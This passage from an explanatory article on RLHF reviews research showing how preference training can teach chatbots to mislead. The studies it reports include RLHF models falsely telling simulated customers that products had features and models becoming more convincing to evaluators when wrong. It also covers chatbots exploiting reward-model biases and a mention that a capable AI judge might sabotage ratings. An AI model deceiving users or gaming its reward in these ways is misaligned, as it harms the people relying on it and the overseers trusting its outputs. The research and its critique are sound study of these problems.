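Suppose they had, and suppose the false positive rate again rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Before training, 51% of answers were wrong, so evaluators would have accepted a wrong answer in 24% of all cases. After training, they would have done so in 20%. The chatbot would be more convincing when wrong but would mislead people slightly less often.

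The programming experiment had milder versions of the same fault. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Telling customers what they hope to hear

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a shopping simulation to test more directly what happens when the person giving approval can't check the answer. The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. In the simulation, a customer who wants a certain feature, such as an OLED screen, asks a chatbot which of three products has it. The chatbot has a list of features, but the customer can see only the prices.

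The researchers took 1,200 scenarios and made three versions of each. In one, the list said that the cheapest product had the feature, in another that it didn't, and in the third it left the matter open. The table shows how often the chatbot told the customer that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF:

| What the list said | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
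|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 76.5%, 94.5% | 87.5%, 97.8% |
| Not stated | 22.3%, 79.1% | 20.9%, 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 18.8%, 70.9% | 11.8%, 67.9% |

After training, both models usually told customers that the product had the feature, even when the list in front of them said it didn't.

To find out whether the models had become confused about the facts or had merely stopped reporting them, the researchers asked about each feature separately as a multiple-choice question. They took the probability p that the model gave to the feature being present and compared it with its claim to the customer, y, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Their Bullshit Index is

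BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. An index near 0 means that the claims closely follow the model's own probabilities, and an index near 1 means that they have almost nothing to do with them.

Suppose a model gives half the features a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. If it answers "yes" for the first half and "no" for the second, the correlation between its probabilities and its answers is 1 and the index is 0. If its probabilities stay the same but it also starts answering "yes" for three-quarters of the unlikely features, the correlation drops to 0.38 and the index rises to 0.62.

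RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had stopped reporting the truth more than they had lost track of it.

The index cannot distinguish an honest model from one that always says the opposite of what it thinks likely. Both would score 0, so a reader also needs to know whether the correlation is positive or negative. The index also requires a good mix of true and false statements. In another test, the researchers report scores of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, but they used only scenarios with bad news to disclose. When the truth is always the same, there is little variation for a correlation to measure, so those two scores are weak evidence that the models ignore the truth.

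#### Simulated customers

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier experiment that produced these models. The feedback for their training came from a larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, rather than from human customers. It played the customer and picked the better of two conversations before it was told whether the purchase had the feature.

The researchers also scored what the customer gained. Buying a product without the required feature counted as −1, buying nothing as 0, and buying a suitable product as up to 1, depending on the price. As Llama 2 trained, its satisfaction ratings rose while this score fell below zero, meaning that customers did worse on average than if they had bought nothing.

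When the simulated customer learned how the purchase had turned out before giving feedback, satisfaction and real benefit rose together. The false claims therefore seem to come from asking for approval before the customer can tell a lie from a correct answer.

The simulation shows what a chatbot learns when its judge can't detect a lie, but not how often human raters are in that position. RLHF also increased misleading language much less outside the shop. Liang and colleagues used an AI model to look for four kinds: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, claims without evidence, and true statements that leave out something important. In the shop, RLHF increased them by 26.8 to 57.8%. In scenarios about 100 other kinds of assistant, such as a financial adviser or a car salesperson, it increased them by 7.9 to 9.9%.

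People barely agreed on which answers contained these faults, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18, so the exact increases should be treated with caution. The counts of false claims about features are more reliable because the researchers could check the claims against the list.

### Does RLHF spoil a model's sense of its own reliability?

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a 70% probability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints a comparison OpenAI made for GPT-4 in 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards.

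Training a model to predict text tends to make it calibrated. If all its high probabilities were a little too high, lowering them would improve its predictions, so training would tend to lower them. Reinforcement learning lacks this correction because it makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not the new probabilities match the facts.

The formula for the best chatbot under RLHF shows how training can make a chatbot overconfident. Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and each is right that often on questions of this kind. If the reward model scores A one point higher and β, which multiplies the reward in this version of the formula, is 2, training raises A's probability to 95%, though A is still right only 70% of the time.

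The trained model also gives more correct answers. Before training, it picked A 70% of the time and B the rest, and was right 58% of the time. After training, it was right 68% of the time because it picked the likelier answer more often. The same change can therefore make a chatbot both less calibrated and more accurate, so the GPT-4 comparison doesn't show that RLHF made the model worse at answering questions.

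*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model that is well calibrated, in the sense of predicting text well, should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues extend the argument and note that a program that looked up a fixed set of answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything, though it would be a poor model of how people write.

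The GPT-4 comparison covers one model from 2023 answering multiple-choice questions with four options. Developers have since changed how they train chatbots, so it is a poor guide to the calibration of current ones. Users also read a chatbot's words rather than its probabilities, and Steyvers and colleagues found that a chatbot's explanations convey little of the information in those probabilities. A developer could therefore fully restore the calibration of the probabilities and still have a chatbot that states its guesses as facts.

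### When approval improves accuracy

RLHF can also remove falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which RLHF, AI feedback and DPO reduced fabrications, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A model trained on the web learns popular myths because people repeat them there. Many raters recognise well-known myths, as Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers usually did, so their choices train the model against repeating them.

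The rise from 49% to 72% in the corrected reading experiment is further evidence that a reward learned from preferences can favour the truth. It doesn't prove that Arena voters are good at checking facts, because the reward model was a language model that could read the story and may have recognised good answers partly through what it had learned before it was trained on any votes.

The gains and the losses can coexist in one chatbot. Suppose half of all questions are easy for raters to check and half are not, and the starting model gets 30% of each kind wrong. On the easy half, right answers lead by 2 points. On the hard half, convincing wrong answers lead by 0.5. At β = 2, the results are:

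| | Wrong before training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions raters can check | 30% | 0.8% |
| Questions raters can't check | 30% | 54% |
| All questions | 30% | 27% |

Accuracy has improved overall, but nearly all the remaining errors are on questions where raters wouldn't notice them. A developer who asked the same raters to look for mistakes would think the chatbot had become almost perfect. These numbers are invented, and overall accuracy could easily fall with a different mix of questions or a different β. But they show why an average accuracy score can't rule out the problem Wen and colleagues describe.

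Differences in the training questions may also help explain why the truthfulness results conflict. Liang and colleagues found that RLHF in the simulated shop lowered Llama 2's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, although the training did not involve misconceptions. The simulated customer could check almost nothing the chatbot said about the products, whereas ordinary preference data covers many subjects, and raters know something about a lot of them.

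### Guessing because the tests reward it

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, explain confident falsehoods differently. They argue that chatbots keep guessing because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", whether a person or a machine marks them.

The guesses begin with gaps in the training text. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. The paper adapts Alan Turing's method of estimating the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the starting model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

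Further training could teach the model to say "I don't know" when it lacks an answer, but the usual scoring discourages this. Suppose two chatbots can each correctly answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test. On the other 40, the first says "I don't know" and the second guesses, with a one in four chance of being right each time. The first scores 60 with no false statements. The second ranks higher on the leaderboard because it scores about 70, despite making about 30 false statements.

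Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though its marking scheme might still rank "I don't know" below a flawed answer.

They propose that each test should state a confidence threshold t, give one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. A chatbot that is right with probability p then expects to score

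p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point. The guessing chatbot's score falls from 70 to 40, and the cautious one keeps its 60. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points.

#### How far this explains the evidence

The argument also applies to rewards that involve no human raters. A program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem normally gives no reward for "I don't know", so a chatbot trained with it still has an incentive to guess.

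The incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe explains why a chatbot answers when it should decline, but not why its wrong answers become harder to spot. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the chatbot still got no credit for admitting ignorance, yet the false positive rate rose much less than it did with the weaker rewards. The evidence about raters explains why a bad answer might come with a convincing argument.

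The two causes can also reinforce each other. Raters mildly prefer answers without hedges, so preference data may make a chatbot less likely to admit ignorance, and a benchmark can then do the same.

The evidence that tests encourage guessing is also indirect. Kalai and colleagues provide mathematics and a survey of benchmarks, but they don't train the same model under two marking schemes and compare the falsehoods each version produces. Companies plausibly tune their chatbots to do well on famous tests, but the paper doesn't measure how much of the guessing comes from this.

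An experiment could separate the explanations by training four copies of one model. Two would get their reward from raters and two from an answer key, and one copy in each pair would also get credit for saying "I don't know". If Kalai and colleagues are right, the credit should reduce false statements under both kinds of reward. If raters' weaknesses matter as well, people should be less likely to catch the errors of the copies trained on approval than those of the copies trained on the answer key.

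### Why a chatbot's error rate doesn't identify the cause

A new chatbot's factual error rate is not enough on its own to judge RLHF, though people often cite it as evidence for or against the method. The rate combines the effects of every stage of training. A chatbot released in 2026 may have learned an error from the web, copied it from another chatbot's example answers, or guessed because a checker gave no credit for declining to answer. Its makers seldom publish the mix of rewards they used.

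A chatbot's error rate also depends on how it is tested. As Kalai and colleagues note, large models seldom make mistakes about facts that many texts repeat, such as Einstein's birthday, so the same chatbot will have a much higher error rate on a test of obscure facts. Letting it use a search engine can lower the rate without any change in training.

Chatbots that decline to answer complicate the comparison further. Suppose one chatbot answers all 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, while another answers only 60 and gets 3 wrong. The second has an error rate of 3% if testers count every question and 5% if they count only those it answered. It also gives fewer correct answers, 57 compared with 80. A patient asking about drug doses would probably want the second chatbot, while someone preparing for a pub quiz might want the first.

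To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers need to compare a model just before and just after it, giving both versions the same questions, tools and freedom to decline to answer. They also need human judges, since an error rate doesn't show which errors a reader would believe. Wen and colleagues used human judges but trained the reading model on fragments of the stories, while Chandna and colleagues supplied the whole stories but had no human judges.

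## Do better raters or other sources of judgement solve the problem?

Better raters and other sources of judgement only partly solve the problem. Careful raters make fewer random mistakes, and raters with more time or better evidence catch more false statements, but neither change does much to reduce the biases that careful people share. Help from AI can even lead raters to make the same new mistakes. A confident tone doesn't affect a program that checks answers, but such a program works only where an answer can be checked.

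### Paying raters to be careful

A rater paid by the task earns as much for guessing as for choosing carefully. To discourage guessing, developers can hide golden questions, whose right answers they already know, among the ordinary comparisons. Raters who answer the golden questions correctly earn a bonus.

The difficulty is finding comparisons with a known answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show mathematically why checking is hard without one. In their model, a rater judges each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. An expert judges the same pairs, and the developer counts how often the two agree. If a careful rater picks answer A with probability p and the expert picks it with probability q, the chance that they agree is

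1/2 + 2η · (p − 1/2) · (q − 1/2)

Suppose p and q are both 0.9 on clear pairs and 0.6 on close ones. On clear pairs, a rater who is always careful agrees with the expert 82% of the time, and one who is careful on only 80% of pairs agrees 75.6% of the time. On close pairs, the rates are 52% and 51.6%. A developer would need to check about 440 clear pairs or about 170,000 close ones to tell the two raters apart with a 5% risk of error either way.

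The researchers also estimated how much checking four existing preference datasets would need, mostly using reward models to supply the probabilities. For three of the datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 pairs per rater. If a rater does 1,000 pairs a week, an expert would have to redo a few hundred every week, and the developer might as well hire the expert to do the rating.

Liu and colleagues prefer to show raters some pairs twice and check whether they repeat their choices. In their main simulation of pay, they assume that careful raters do so 99% of the time. In the small repeat test with people's own ChatGPT questions, the figure was only 68%. If careful raters are no more consistent than that, telling the same two raters apart would take about 1,900 repeated pairs. A rater who always picks the longer answer would repeat every choice and pass the check.

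#### A test with 90 raters

Shang Liu also led a study that tried golden questions on real people. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these questions need clear answers and should look like the rest of the work. They choose the pairs for which a reward model's predictions are most certain. Among the top tenth of pairs by certainty, the predictions matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets the study examined.

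They hired 90 people through Prolific, a site that recruits participants for online studies. Each person picked the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were golden questions. For half the participants, these looked like the other pairs, and for the other half, they included an instruction to pick a particular answer. Anyone who got both golden questions right earned a bonus worth half the base pay.

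| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other pairs: people who got both golden questions right | Accuracy on the other pairs: people who missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like an ordinary pair | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Included an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The researchers conclude that disguised golden questions are better at identifying good raters, but the evidence is thin. Each person's accuracy is based on seven pairs, so one pair changes it by 14 percentage points, and the gap in the first row is only 4.1 points larger than the gap in the second. At least one of the instructions also told people to pick an answer that explained how to hurt an ex-partner on social media. The task was to pick the safer answer, so anyone who did it conscientiously would have failed that check.

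Every participant could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether bonuses make people more careful. It also used pairs with relatively clear answers, where raters need help least.

Using a reward model to choose golden questions carries a further risk. If the model has learned to favour long, confident answers, it may assign the highest certainty to some pairs in which such an answer is wrong, and raters who choose correctly would lose their bonus. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts review the questions first, which would help if the experts notice the mistakes.

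#### A bonus or a rate for each correct answer?

Both papers compare a single bonus for passing the checks with pay that rises steadily with the share of checks passed. They measure how much worse off the developer is than if it could observe raters' effort directly. With n checks, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for steadily rising pay. Increasing the checks from 100 to 400 cuts the loss to about 44% of its original size with the bonus and to 25% with steadily rising pay.

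A bonus for reaching a pass mark does worse than pay that rises with the score, because raters can ease off until they are just above the mark. More checks make the result more predictable, so raters can safely aim closer to the mark. With rising pay, they lose a little money whenever they ease off.

These comparisons rest on proofs and simulations, and neither paper tests both schemes on paid raters. Both papers also assume that the main problem is lack of effort. Better pay might persuade a rater to look up whether knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, but it won't help one who is already sure that it does.

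### Time, practice and expertise

Slower and more practised raters seem to judge facts better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, had people recruited through Prolific check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. The participants could search the web but weren't selected for skill at checking facts. Individuals agreed with the verdicts of higher-quality raters 75.1% of the time.

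Taking the majority verdict of five or six people raised this to 80.6%. If people's mistakes had been independent and every sentence equally hard, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Evidently people tended to misjudge the same sentences, so extra raters helped little.

In a later round, individuals from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time. The researchers attribute the improvement to practice. But people also spent almost five minutes on each sentence, up from less than two and a half, and some of the weaker raters may have left. One person in the later round was more accurate than the majority vote of five or six people in the first, and took about a third of their combined time. A developer with a fixed budget might do better to buy fewer ratings and have raters spend longer on each.

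Professional experience does not guarantee that raters catch mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors reviewed code ChatGPT had written. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, took a median of about 50 minutes per review, and could run the code and consult reference manuals. They still caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than a language model did.

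The researchers' main explanation is that people wrote shorter reviews. They also found that contractors sometimes didn't know the Python library involved, and that some of the bugs were hard to find. An "expert" in preference data may therefore know the field but not the detail that an answer depends on.

Time is the main constraint. At 50 minutes per answer, reviewing one answer for each of the roughly 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's preference data would take 27,500 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person. Developers could review a small share of answers this carefully, but they would need a way to tell which ones warrant it.

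### Asking about accuracy separately

When a rater gives one overall verdict, a pleasant style can make up for a false claim. If raters score accuracy and style separately, the developer can decide how much each should count.

Suppose a wrong answer loses 0.5 points against a correct one for its mistake but gains 1.0 for its confident wording, so it leads by 0.5. If the developer cuts the weight on style to a fifth of its former value, the wrong answer gains only 0.2 for its wording and trails by 0.3. But if raters overlook the mistake, the wrong answer loses no points for it and still leads by 0.2.

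McAleese and colleagues asked raters to mark separately whether a code review caught a particular bug, whether it covered all the serious problems, whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how helpful it was overall. Longer reviews caught more bugs but also contained more false alarms. A single score would have combined this benefit and harm.

These raters had an unusual advantage because they often knew what the review was supposed to find. Contractors had inserted bugs into the code and described them, and other raters saw those descriptions. Raters agreed more when they had a description. Planting a mistake is also a practical way to make a golden question, since the developer then knows the answer without relying on a reward model. However, planted bugs differ from the mistakes chatbots make on their own.

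When raters have no known answer to check against, tone can still influence their accuracy ratings, even if accuracy is a separate question, as happened with Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers. Clear instructions can even add a bias, as the instructions for social harmony did in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment.

### AI help for raters

An AI assistant can tell raters things they don't know. But they may also accept its mistakes, which the developer then collects as human judgements.

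OpenAI built an early assistant of this kind, CriticGPT, from GPT-4. It reads a question and an answer, then quotes parts of the answer and explains what is wrong with them. OpenAI trained it with RLHF, using people's ratings of its criticisms. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred language models' reviews to contractors' reviews in 63% of cases.

McAleese and colleagues then gave contractors CriticGPT's comments to keep, edit or delete. The resulting reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews people wrote alone, and contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's own. But they were no more complete than CriticGPT's. The contractors mainly helped by deleting bad comments and seldom added anything CriticGPT had missed. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT did better than people without it 60% of the time,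 a modest gain since 50% would mean no difference.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer with its criticism, and in 24% of cases people found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated answers that had been called flawless without seeing any criticism, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. Part of the difference arises because the first group included only answers CriticGPT had flagged. Flagging is useful in itself because it shows developers where to spend their raters' time.

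The study did not train a chatbot on the improved ratings. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and that consistent new biases could make RLHF worse. They also did not know how many false alarms would be worth accepting to catch one more bug.

#### Evidence or verdicts?

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an assistant's work raters should see. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They showed different parts of this work to separate groups of raters and looked at the 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was lowest.

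Raters who saw the AI assistant's reasoning and verdicts were right up to 86% of the time when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than people with no help, even though the form had warned them in several places that the assistant could be mistaken.

Raters who saw only the search results and quotations did better overall. They had no verdict to copy, so they had to judge the evidence themselves. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, they were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

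In the later round, when raters were more accurate anyway, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning with its verdicts and confidence made people less accurate than they were on their own. A developer would have to keep testing whether an assistant still helps as its raters improve.

#### Help that makes raters agree with the AI

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found much the same problem in a broader test. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions about facts, reasoning, values, bias, and unsafe or deceptive behaviour by AI systems, and tested two kinds of AI help for these raters. Anthropic's Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without recommending one. Gemini split each question into parts, answered the parts where its confidence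 was high, and left the rest to the rater.

Overall, the help seemed to make little difference. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's and 64.5% with Gemini's. But on questions that Sonnet alone got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with its help. For Gemini, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People became more accurate on questions the model got right, but they lost much of their ability to correct its mistakes.

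Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another on its list was right, only 11% of people who chose from the list picked the right answer on a dataset about deception, and 16% did on one about values. Picking at random would have done better. Sonnet may have given more persuasive reasons for its favourite, or people may have been drawn to the same wrong answer for the same reasons.

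The effect varied a lot by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on a dataset about bias and fairness, but Sonnet's help lowered it by 26.3 points on a factual dataset. Sonnet couldn't search the web when it helped raters, which may explain part of that drop. Shi and colleagues also caution that they compared groups of ratings and did not establish that the help caused the differences. If Sonnet's help did lower accuracy, many raters would share one model's mistakes, which would be a serious problem for preference data.

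### Dividing the work between people and AI

A developer can divide questions between an AI and human raters, without showing the raters the AI's verdicts. Jain and colleagues did this based on an AI fact-checker's confidence. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They measured confidence as the share of runs that gave that verdict. Where the share was 62% or less, they used the majority verdict of human raters instead. This applied to 280 of the 1,918 sentences, about 15%.

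| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the uncertain 15% | 89.3% |
| The same, with search results and quotations for the people | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the sentences it was unsure about, where they were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. When raters had search results and quotations, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of those sentences. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, though a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

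Shi and colleagues could not repeat this success across their wider set of tasks, though there was much room for improvement. Sonnet alone was right 65.3% of the time. On another 12.7% of all questions, Sonnet was wrong and people were right, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time.

The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, with several rules for choosing between the person and the model. Even when they kept the rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, the average result was 0.3 percentage points lower than the result from always using the person or the model, whichever was better overall.

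The rules failed because the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. In a random pair of Sonnet's answers, one right and one wrong, its stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. DeepMind had trained its fact-checker for one task and could set a cut-off for that task. Shi and colleagues fitted one set of rules across several tasks, also applied them to some new ones, and had deliberately chosen questions that were hard for models.

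Both studies needed known answers to test whether dividing the work helped. Most preference data has none, so a developer would have to set the cut-off using questions with known answers and hope that it also works for the rest.

### AI judges in place of people

Using an AI judge for everything saves the most money, and it can fill gaps in raters' knowledge, as the DeepMind fact-checker did. But GPT-4 favors longer answers, as people do, and reward models, which act as AI judges during training, also tend to give hedged answers lower scores.

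Repeating the judgement doesn't remove such a bias. The DeepMind fact-checker combined up to 50 verdicts on each sentence and still got 12.3% of the sentences wrong. A developer would do better to add a judge that makes different mistakes.

A second AI model may not be different enough from the first. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the mistakes of Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between the mistakes of people and models. On questions set aside for testing, someone who always knew which of the two models to trust would have been right 74.9% of the time, or 78.1 to 79.1% if the choice was between a group of people and one model. So people added correct answers that a second model didn't, even though they were slightly less accurate overall.

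The correlation doesn't show why the models go wrong together. They may have learned the same false claims from the web, or their developers may have trained them on similar preferences. The correlation was also measured on questions with known answers, so it can't show how much two AI judges share a bias toward bullet points.

### Answers that a program can check

Running a program's tests or comparing a solution with a known answer can replace the rater's judgement for some questions. A wrong answer then earns no reward, however long or confidently worded it is. If the check is correct, it avoids raters' random errors, shared biases and gaps in knowledge.

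However, checks can be too narrow. McAleese and colleagues describe a function that should open files only inside a folder called "safedir". ChatGPT's version was insecure because it checked only how the file's path began. A folder called "safedir-old" begins the same way, so the function would open its files too. This program would pass a test with one file inside the right folder and one in a completely different place. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing only the two simplest tests, they got programs with errors that people found harder to spot.

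A larger set of tests would catch more of these mistakes, but the reward would still cover only what somebody had thought to test. The reward also doesn't measure whether the code is easy to read, or whether the user would have been better off with a different program.

Outside mathematics and code, a check usually covers only part of an answer. An answer key could show that "no" is the correct answer to the question about knuckle-cracking, but not whether the explanation was clear, whether the hedge about small studies was justified, or whether someone with sore hands should have been told to see a doctor. Open questions, such as whether to leave a job, are even harder to check because they have no answer key, and the person who asked may still not know ten years later whether the advice was good.

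### What only people can judge

For many qualities, the only measure is what people think. If a reader finds a condolence letter cold, the letter has failed, and no test could prove the reader wrong. Jain and colleagues' strongest argument for keeping people involved is that humans are by definition more accurate than any AI about what humans prefer. An AI judge might predict those preferences very well, but the developer would have to ask people to find out whether it did.

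People's values also change, and new situations raise questions that nobody has answered yet. An AI judge trained on old preferences could keep applying them after people had changed their minds. Jain and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI judge might sabotage the ratings, and that society has much more experience guarding against dishonest people than dishonest machines. A developer who used only AI judges would therefore still need some human judgements to train and test them.

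This argument doesn't show that people are reliable on questions of fact, and it applies fully only when they judge on their own behalf. A contractor who rates a poem for a stranger is predicting what the stranger wants, as an AI judge would, and can be wrong.

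## Can the biases be taken out of the reward?

Developers can remove much of a reward model's preference for features such as length or a confident tone. But a chatbot trained on the corrected reward may develop a new fault. In one experiment, a chatbot trained with a penalty for length gave shorter answers but more false ones, and the usual tests of reward models would not have caught the problem.

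### What current reward models have learned

Reward models still give lower scores to answers that admit doubt. For *One Bias After Another*, Stanford researchers tested five public reward models. One was from 2023 and built on the language model DeBERTa. The other four were recent and included the leader of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models' accuracy. The researchers took questions with known answers and began some of the answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

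They argue that a reward model with knowledge of the subject should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. Overall, all five models scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the top model on RewardBench 2 ranked the hedged wrong answer higher only 2.4% of the time. The one clear exception was a reward model from the research institute AllenAI, which ranked hedged wrong answers higher 63% of the time on one of the four question sets.

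The reward models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer began with a hedge and the wrong one didn't. The leading model scored the hedged correct answer above the unhedged wrong one on only 46% of MMLU questions.

Leng and colleagues (2025) attached confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to answers and found that reward models treat confidence as a sign of quality even when it is stated as a number. The Stanford researchers ran a similar test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". A well-calibrated reward model would favour "high" mainly on questions it could answer correctly. The rank correlation between the label a model favoured and whether it had picked the right answer was 0.35 at best and close to zero for the oldest model.

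The researchers tested for length bias using school mathematics problems. They paired a wrong solution of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, then with the same correct solution padded to about 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model chose the correct solution. The last column shows the effect of a correction explained below.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded, after correction |
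|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B (leader) | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The oldest model could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones and rewarded length. The newer ones chose the correct solution less often when it was padded, by 8 to 25 percentage points. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. A padded solution to a simple sum may deserve a lower score than a concise one, but it should still score higher than a wrong answer.

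On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, the same newer models still tended to score longer answers higher, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.47. Some of those longer answers were probably better, but a reward model can evidently penalise length on one kind of question and reward it on another. A developer therefore can't describe its length bias with a single number.

Reward models also differ from people in the styles they favor, a mismatch that *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj et al., 2026) examines. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers from Arena votes in which style conflicts with the voters' preference. The models picked the preferred answer only 33% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Because the researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs, this figure doesn't measure how often reward models and voters disagree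 in general.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated audit by Wang and colleagues (2026) of the top-ranked reward model on RewardBench 2. Of 17 features tested, the reward model favoured 10 that a strong language model rated as making answers worse. They included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

### Correcting the data or the score

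Developers can balance the preference data by length, as Singhal and colleagues did. On WebGPT, this removed the reward model's preference for length, but the model could then hardly predict raters' choices. Developers can also add pairs in which they have altered one surface feature, so that the feature no longer predicts the winner. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tune reward models on such altered answers.

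Subtracting a length term requires no retraining of the reward model:

corrected score = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

With λ = 1, a 300-token answer loses two points relative to a 100-token one. If the extra 200 tokens contained useful advice worth 1.5 points, the better answer would score lower. Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a smooth curve of score against length and subtract it, so they don't have to choose one rate for every length. Park and colleagues (2024) build a similar penalty into the training objective for DPO. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived for agreeing with false beliefs also works by subtraction.

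ODIN (Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains the reward model to produce separate scores for length and quality, then trains the chatbot on the quality score alone. This works only to the extent that length and quality can be separated in the data. If detailed answers in the data are always long, the reward model can't learn how raters would judge a short answer with the same detail.

Developers can also use an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the average or the lowest. If three models score a strange answer at 5, 1 and 0, the average is 2 and the lowest is 0, so a chatbot gains less by exploiting one model's mistake. But if all three favour confident answers, the ensemble will too. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) report that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the exploitation of reward models.

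#### Removing a direction

The correction in the table works inside the reward model. Just before it calculates a score, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, its activations h. The Stanford researchers average these activations over several hundred padded answers and over the matching concise ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, is a direction p that stands for length. They then remove the part of h that lies along p:

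h′ = h − α · (p · h) · p

Here p · h measures how far the activations point in the direction of length, and α sets how much of that to remove. In a toy model whose activations are two numbers, with h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0), setting α to 1 gives (0, 4) and setting it to 0.5 gives (1.5, 4). The reward model then calculates its score from h′ as usual. To correct several biases at once, the researchers remove several directions.

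BiasReducer changes the weights that turn the activations into a score, not the activations themselves. When the score is a simple weighted sum of the activations, removing a direction from the weights changes the score exactly as removing it from the activations would. The main difference is how BiasReducer finds directions and decides which ones to remove.

#### Estimating each rater's bias

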